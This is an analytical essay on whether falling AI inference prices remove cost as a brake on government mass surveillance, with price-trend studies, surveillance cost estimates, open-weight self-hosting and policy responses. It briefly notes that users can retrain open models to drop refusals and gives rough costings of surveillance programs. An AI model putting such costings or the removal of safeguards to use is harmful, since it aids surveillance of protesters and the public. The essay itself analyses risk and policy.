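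### Which uses the limit still restrains

At late-2026 prices, cost clearly prevents mass surveillance in which one of the best models analyzes every frame from every camera. It also makes the unfiltered program with a cheap model very difficult for a national government, and probably impossible for a poorer country with as many cameras. It does little to prevent the filtered version, because access to the cameras would cost more than the models.

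Text is far cheaper to process than video. The police agency's conversation summaries would use about a three-thousandth as many tokens as the cameras, and GPT-5.6 Luna would write them for about $23 million a year, a small fraction of the Fable 5.2 price. Just Security describes a commercial database of internet traffic, bought by several branches of the US military, that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. If each record took 50 tokens, a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens could process them all for about $180 million a year. At $5 per million tokens, the same work would cost about $9 billion, a large sum for one program but one the US government could afford.

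High cost also gives little protection to people whom a government has already singled out. Schneier points out that stored data lets an agency investigate the past without having known in advance whom to watch. An agency could wait until after a demonstration and then examine one day of video from the 500 nearest cameras. Doing this for 1,000 demonstrations a year would cost about $22 million with the $5 model and $430,000 with the cheap one. Like the Army's Vietnam-era program, this surveillance would concentrate on people who protest and leave most others alone.

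High cost and the labs' own restrictions both limit surveillance most when it requires the most capable models, which are expensive and run under a lab's usage policy. A government can avoid both limits by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Dwarkesh expects governments to do this if the leading labs refuse them, because such a model would be "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". A lab's refusal makes the most difference when a government needs one of the best models and can easily afford it, as might be the case if it wanted to search a year of private messages for the organizers of a protest movement.

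## Whether falling prices remove the limit

Dwarkesh's camera estimate used a March 2026 price of 10 cents per million tokens. He expected that price to fall because "a given level of AI ability gets 10x cheaper year over year". At that rate, using a model to watch every camera in the United States would cost about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. By 2030, it might cost less than remodelling the White House. After that, he argued, only a shared political expectation would keep the government from doing it.

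The argument has four premises:

1. The price of a fixed level of capability falls fast.
2. Buyers of risky uses get the lower prices.
3. High cost was what held those uses back.
4. Nothing else will hold them back.

The first is mostly true. The other three are true for some buyers and uses and false for others.

### How fast prices fall

A fixed-capability price is the price of the cheapest model available at the time that reaches a given level of performance. It can fall while the newest model's price rises, just as a computer as fast as a 2015 laptop gets cheaper every year even if new laptops don't.

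Epoch AI, a research group, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given test score fell up to early 2025. For each of six tests, its researchers took a score that an earlier model had reached, found the cheapest model that matched or beat it at each later date, and fitted a trend. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. Across all the tests and scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

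Those figures are probably too high as a guide to what customers pay now. The study left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long working before they answer. The fastest declines also began only after January 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the earlier study isn't ideal evidence, partly because developers may have trained their models on the test questions.

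Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the first problem by costing the whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the price of those tokens, so a cheap model that wrote at great length got no unfair credit. They then fitted

**log(price) = a + b × score + c × time**

where *c* measures how the price changes over time among models with the same score. If *c* is −1.6 a year, for instance, the price falls about fivefold a year. Their main estimates used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. When they included every model, the declines were slower.

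In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) instead measured the price per token within each price tier, regardless of model quality. Prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, while prices for the most expensive models showed almost no trend. The trend lines fit the data weakly, and because Du defined each tier by its price, prices within a tier had limited room to fall.

| Measurement | Period | Factor by which the price falls each year |
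| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, price per token at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 (range 2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, competition mathematics | Same | 11.7 (range 5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software repairs | Same | 4.7 (range 0.7 to 32) |
| Epoch AI, 27% on a hard mathematics test | April to December 2025 | About 5 |
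| Anthropic's list price for Mythos-class models | April to November 2026 | About 7 |
| Du, cheapest tier, whatever the quality | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 |

The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its range includes the possibility of no decline. The fifth row takes a threefold fall over eight months and scales it up to a full year. The sixth compares Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens with Fable 5.2 at $8 seven months later. It may exaggerate the trend because Anthropic set the Mythos Preview price for a few large organizations. In February 2026, Epoch AI summarized the decline as "very roughly" five to tenfold a year. Dwarkesh's tenfold figure is therefore at the top of the plausible range for capable models, and fivefold is a safer assumption.

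Perhaps neither figure applies to the cameras, because taking notes on footage is an easy task that cheap models already do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can read images, already cost 10 cents per million input tokens in February 2025, about a year before Dwarkesh used the same price. By then, 10 cents probably bought a better model, but an agency satisfied with the old one may not have saved much.

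If prices fall tenfold a year, the $31.5 billion camera bill drops below $1 billion in 18 months. At fivefold a year it takes just over two years, and at 1.7-fold it takes six and a half. None of these tests measured how well models describe video, so even the slow rate is an extrapolation.

The decline in prices may also slow. The investment firm a16z noted that part of it came from competition between companies hosting the same open-weight models, which reduced their profit margins. Those margins can't shrink forever. Epoch AI also says that models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be unreliable outside benchmark tests.

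### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

In the autumn of 2026, the average price paid for tokens fell while the chips that produce them became more expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price paid per token fell 39% in one month, while chip rents rose. Some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models, so it doesn't show that any particular model became 39% cheaper. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1.

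Both can happen because the cost of a token is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the rent actually paid in mid-October for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, at $2.74 an hour, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. If a chip rented for $2.74 an hour produces 10 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost 27 cents. If the rent then rises 20% but better software triples the output, the same million cost 11 cents.

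Software has been improving at about that rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual decline in prices to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

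Rising rents for computing still slow the fall in prices. For open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given science score fell 4.6-fold a year, partly because hardware costs fell 30% a year. If the cost of a given amount of computing rose 20% a year instead, the same software improvements would cut prices only 2.7-fold a year. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that the usual rent of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt had already started to rise, and that it might have to reach $25 million to $50 million for OpenAI and Anthropic to get most of the world's computing in 2028.

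Costs have risen for buyers who want the best available performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, prices fall tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so achieving the top score costs ten times as much as before.

Most of the extra computing goes into longer work. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can take 20 to 100 turns per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, examines whether agents were getting more expensive compared with people. It draws on a chart from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

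Ord divided the spending needed to reach a given task length by the hours a human engineer would take. The lowest cost per hour of human work replaced was $40 for OpenAI's o3 and 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what the engineer would cost. On tasks of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

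Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which seems generous for so few models. He warned that the OpenAI figures used estimated prices and might be several times too high. The chart also plots the budget for each task, which a few long tasks can push well above what most tasks use. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar figures are out of date, but it is still plausible that a model costs the most to run on tasks at the edge of its abilities.

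Ord also makes a broader argument, which Epoch AI summarizes and answers. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Ord thinks its main benefit is that models can make good use of longer outputs. A lab can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for each long output. Epoch AI agrees that this cost is real but expects it to be temporary. If a job costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, a tenfold annual decline would bring the price to $500 two years later.

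The police agency example shows how both sides can be right. A model reads about 2,500 tokens to summarize a conversation. If the agency also had an agent look up the speakers in other databases, over 50 turns of 10,000 tokens each, the agent would read 500,000 tokens, or 200 times as many. With prices falling fivefold a year, it would take more than three years for that search to cost as little as the summary does now. But the agency doesn't need to investigate everyone. If it sent one conversation in a thousand to the agent, the extra input would cost about $146 million a year at the Fable 5.2 price, a fifth of what it already pays to read the conversations.

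The second premise therefore holds well for bulk surveillance, where the task stays the same and the work can wait until prices fall. It holds only after a delay for a buyer who needs the newest abilities, such as someone trying to break into a well-defended network. That buyer may be willing to pay the higher price anyway if the target is a bank, since the theft could bring in more than the attack costs.

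### Whether the price was the obstacle

A lower price changes behavior only for those who were holding back because of the price. Its effect therefore differs greatly between a lab with scarce chips, an agency with a limited budget and a buyer who runs the model alone.

Suppose a model becomes five times cheaper to run and the lab cuts its price fivefold. The police agency's program then needs a fifth as many chips and brings in a fifth as much revenue. The lab earns the same amount per megawatt from the program, so it has the same financial reason to prefer its other customers. The program's power needs would fall from about 18 megawatts to less than 4, but a large lab could have supplied 18 anyway. Cheaper tokens would weaken the lab's restraint only if they left idle chips that the lab had committed to pay for whether or not it used them. There was little sign of idle chips in November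 2026, when paid token use grew 79% in a month.

An agency's budget limits it more directly, but the price of processing text was already low enough. A small model could write the police agency's summaries for about $23 million a year, so another fivefold price cut would save $18 million and probably wouldn't change the agency's plans. If prices fell fivefold a year for two years, running the models for the unfiltered camera program would cost about $1.3 billion, which could fit inside a classified budget. Connecting the cameras and paying officers to check false alarms would not get cheaper at the same rate. Once the models cost a few hundred million dollars, what the government could afford would depend on those other expenses.

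Neither a lab's prices nor its usage policy restrains a government or criminal that runs an open-weight model.

There is some evidence that better and cheaper AI doesn't immediately cause more harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5 went on sale. Three months is a short time, and a poll of households would miss an attack on a company or a foreign ministry. Still, if only cost and access had held hackers back, the polls might have detected an increase by September. Criminals also need a target, a way to collect the money and some confidence that the police won't find them.

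### Running a model without asking a lab

Patel described how little it takes to start a business selling answers from an open-weight model. The owner buys or rents a rack of chips, downloads the weights of a model such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, installs free software to run it, and lists it on a marketplace. Patel said this is "not trivial, but it's not rocket science", and that AI coding tools could help with the setup. An agency that only wants to process its own data doesn't need to list the model on a marketplace.

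This would cost the police agency roughly $29 million a year, compared with nearly $900 million for Fable 5.2 at list price. If a server with eight H100 chips reads 20,000 tokens a second, the agency would need about 150 servers to keep up with a hundred million conversations a day. That speed is a guess, and it depends heavily on the model. At $2.74 an hour per chip, each server would cost about $192,000 a year. The agency would also need engineers, but no lab would know that the program existed.

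Open-weight models are now good enough for much of this work. In the data that Gundlach and colleagues collected up to November 2025, they were the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had the highest scores. New abilities have also reached open-weight models soon after appearing in closed ones.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56%, $6.00 per million tokens (June 2024) | DeepSeek-V3, 57%, $0.48 (December 2024) | Six months later, 12 times cheaper |
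| Step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1, $15 per million input tokens (late 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, $0.55 (early 2025) | A few months later, 27 times cheaper |
| Notes on camera footage | Opus 4.8, $5 per million input tokens (2026) | Dwarkesh's "pretty good" model, $0.10 (March 2026) | 50 times cheaper, no wait |
| Hacking | The best closed models | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | Six to seven months behind |

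The first row uses Epoch AI's price data, the second uses Du's, and the last uses an index of hacking ability that Epoch AI maintains. The two reasoning models weren't equally good at everything, so the second row compares prices for similar products more than for identical quality.

The gap in hacking ability is the most worrying. A model six to seven months behind in mid-October matched closed models from about March or April, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. The index figure alone doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 can do what Mythos could. But if the lag is typical, refusing to sell a hacking ability delays its spread by months, and Anthropic's safeguards won't apply to the version people download. Even if the developer trained that model to refuse dangerous requests, a skilled user can retrain it to comply.

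For camera notes, a lab's refusal hardly delays the buyer. Dwarkesh expected the best models of early 2027 to make mass surveillance practical, and open models to match them by late 2027 or 2028.

A refusal still has some value. Six months gave the makers of browsers and operating systems time to fix the flaws that Mythos found. The best closed models also make fewer mistakes, which matters to an agency that acts on their answers. Dwarkesh himself praised Anthropic's refusal because it helped set a norm, which can influence people who would never have needed Claude. But a lab can't count on its refusal to prevent a use that last year's models can already support.

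### What could replace the cost limit

Just Security describes several attempts to restrict the personal data that agencies buy. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in 2026. If prices fell fivefold each year, the cost of having a capable model read such data would have fallen about 25-fold over those two years.

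Congress can act when the public knows what is happening. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress reformed the program and later ended it. But the agency had already run it for years, with secret court approval, under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials had argued that every record was relevant because some might prove useful later. A new law would need wording that is harder to interpret so broadly.

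Rules within the executive branch are easier to change. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a framework due in September.

A government could refuse to buy AI for surveillance unless the contract required audits and a record of every search. Under Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon instead asks suppliers to permit any lawful use. A 2024 policy on data that agencies buy lists useful precautions, such as written justifications and the deletion of Americans' records, but each agency decides which ones it needs. Falling prices also make procurement rules easier to avoid. An agency that downloads an open-weight model doesn't sign an AI contract, and a town spending a few thousand dollars on camera analysis may not need anyone's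 approval.

Mass surveillance used to require many people, any of whom could refuse to take part or tell a journalist. As examples of such refusals, Dwarkesh cites the East German border guards who did not shoot in 1989 and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A program run by AI needs far fewer people. Even if the models cost as much as the analysts they replaced, the public would lose the protection of thousands of employees who might object.

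A model could refuse an abusive order, and Dwarkesh thinks it matters that AI systems have a robust sense of morality. But he acknowledges that someone has to decide what the model should object to, and that a military may not accept the supplier's decision. Human staff can't be relied on to refuse such orders either, since the Army had 1,500 agents watching protesters and other groups during the Vietnam War.

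Lower prices also make monitoring cheaper for auditors and labs. If an agency's staff made a million searches a day and each search left a 2,500-token record, an inspector could have a model check every record for about $250 a day, at 10 cents per million tokens. No inspector could have hired enough people to do that. Screening for misuse now adds only about 1% to labs' computing.

But an inspector needs access to the records, which cheap tokens don't provide. A lab can't monitor a customer who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Dwarkesh looked for a way citizens could use AI to check the government as effectively as the government could use it to watch them, and he doubted there was one. The government already has the data, the police and the power to keep its searches secret. Cheap monitoring is therefore most useful when a law forces agencies to hand over their records.

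Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40% to 50% of the computing capacity added in 2027. If a few companies end up with most of the world's chips, a government might be unable to run a very large program without asking one of them. That would restore some of the influence labs lose to open-weight models. Labs would still gain little influence over programs that filter their data first, because those need few chips, and a government could also buy its own chips.

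The fourth premise is too strong, since each of these limits would stop some uses. But none of them takes effect automatically when prices fall. Legislators have to pass the laws and inspectors have to get the records, whereas high costs limited use without anyone having to act.

### High cost also blocks good uses

The risk of misuse doesn't justify governments or labs keeping AI expensive, because high prices exclude buyers who can't pay, and they aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. The national library has a much smaller budget than the police agency and would be priced out first. A defence lawyer who wants to search a month of street footage for evidence of a client's innocence may also have less to spend than the prosecutor.

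High prices also hinder safety work. Gundlach and colleagues found that a single run of a software test could cost thousands of dollars on some models, and they cite an OpenAI model that cost about $3,000 per task on a reasoning test. They warn that such costs are prohibitive for independent and academic testers. University researchers who might check a lab's claims about its model often can't afford the tests that the lab can. If the cost of the best performance keeps rising, Gundlach and colleagues expect access to concentrate among wealthy users and organizations. Those would include the large governments best able to run mass surveillance.

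Keeping the price up would also be difficult. Much of the decline comes from better software, which spreads quickly once someone publishes it, and companies in several countries compete to sell AI services that use it. A tax on computing in one country would raise costs for its libraries and hospitals while foreign hosts kept offering the same open-weight models.

People who worry about the disappearing limit can accept all of this. They are concerned that high cost, which protected the public when no law did, may disappear before a law is passed. Legislators may have a few years left to act on uses that are still expensive, such as having a top model examine every frame from every camera, but they are already late to act on bulk message reading, which is no longer expensive.

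Dwarkesh favors bans on specific destructive uses and laws on how the government may use AI. He opposes a broad AI regulator because officials could use vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish a company that refuses to help them. A narrow law can also distinguish between buyers who face the same price. It could forbid the police agency to read everyone's messages while allowing the library to summarize its letters, however low the price falls.
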